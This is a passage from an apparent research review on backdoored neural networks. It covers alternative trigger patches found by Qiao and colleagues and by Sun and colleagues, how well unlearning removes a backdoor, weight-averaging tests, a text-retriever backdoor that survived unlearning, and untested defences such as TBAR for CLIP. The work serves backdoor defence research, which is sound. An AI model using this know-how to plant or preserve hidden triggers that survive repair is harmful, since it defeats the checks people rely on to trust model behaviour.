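The best evidence for alternative triggers comes from older work on small patches. Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, planted 3 × 3 patches in CIFAR-10 networks and trained a generator to produce as many working patches as it could, some of which worked better than the attacker's own. For a chequerboard trigger, the working patches included the chequerboard, its inverse and a range of patterns in between.

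A single one of these patches works on many images, unlike the changes that Abad and colleagues compute. As a control, Qiao and colleagues aimed the same method at the nine classes that no attacker had targeted. The average ASR stayed below 5.8%, compared with more than 94.3% for the real target class, so nine pixels are evidently too few to fool the network without the backdoor.

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, used human judgement to find larger patches. They computed exaggerated adversarial examples, looked for suspicious areas of colour and used the colours or cropped pieces as new patches. On one five-class ImageNet network, the best patch had an ASR of 89.20%, compared with 72.60% for the original trigger. In a small user study, patches made by five participants who were new to backdoors had an average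 ASR of 97% on backdoored networks and 6% on clean ones.

A backdoor can therefore respond to patterns that the attacker never used, and the ordinary fragility of neural networks does not fully explain this. Neither paper shows whether such patches still work after a defender has unlearned the original trigger. Sun and colleagues did not repair their networks. Qiao and colleagues retrained theirs on many generated patches, which left an average ASR of 3.4%, close to the 2.4% they got by retraining on the original trigger, but they measured both figures with the original trigger only.

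### Unlearning the alternative triggers

Abad and colleagues also tried fine-tuning networks on the alternative triggers, paired with correct labels, but this hardly helped. On CIFAR-10, the alternative triggers still succeeded on more than 95% of images for the patch, blend and warp backdoors, with either architecture. They conclude that suppressing some patterns leaves the backdoor region intact, so the search can find others there. But each image has its own pattern, so training on one set of patterns may teach the network little about the next set, and the same could happen in a clean network.

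Min and colleagues tested relearning by retraining repaired networks on a few poisoned samples. Their results suggest that unlearning the true trigger does more than break the link between that trigger and the region. If the region had been intact, the networks should have relearned this link quickly. But after the retraining, the highest ASR for any of the four triggers on CIFAR-10 was 6.28%, for SSBA, whose hidden noise differs from image to image.

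They also averaged the weights of the repaired and backdoored networks in different proportions. For networks repaired without the true trigger, the ASR rose above 20% once the backdoored weights made up more than half of the mixture. For networks repaired with the true trigger, the ASR stayed low until the backdoored share exceeded about 80%. Repairing with the true trigger had evidently moved the weights much further from the backdoor. However, both tests used the original trigger, so a network could pass them and still respond to other patches.

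Planting a backdoor and then unlearning it failed as a defence for a text retriever, a model that selects documents for a search query. In *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), planting the backdoor raised the share of triggered queries that led to the defender's chosen document to 100%, and unlearning it lowered the share to 0%, but the original backdoor kept working. This case differs from an alternative trigger because the two backdoors were trained separately.

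Nobody appears to have tested whether TBAR, which subtracts the trigger's effect from CLIP's weights, also stops alternative triggers. Qiao and colleagues' patches would suit tests of both TBAR and relabelled fine-tuning. The defender would collect patches that activate the backdoor, unlearn only the original trigger, and then measure each patch's ASR. Such small patches rarely work on a model without a backdoor, so any that still worked would be unlikely to be ordinary adversarial examples.
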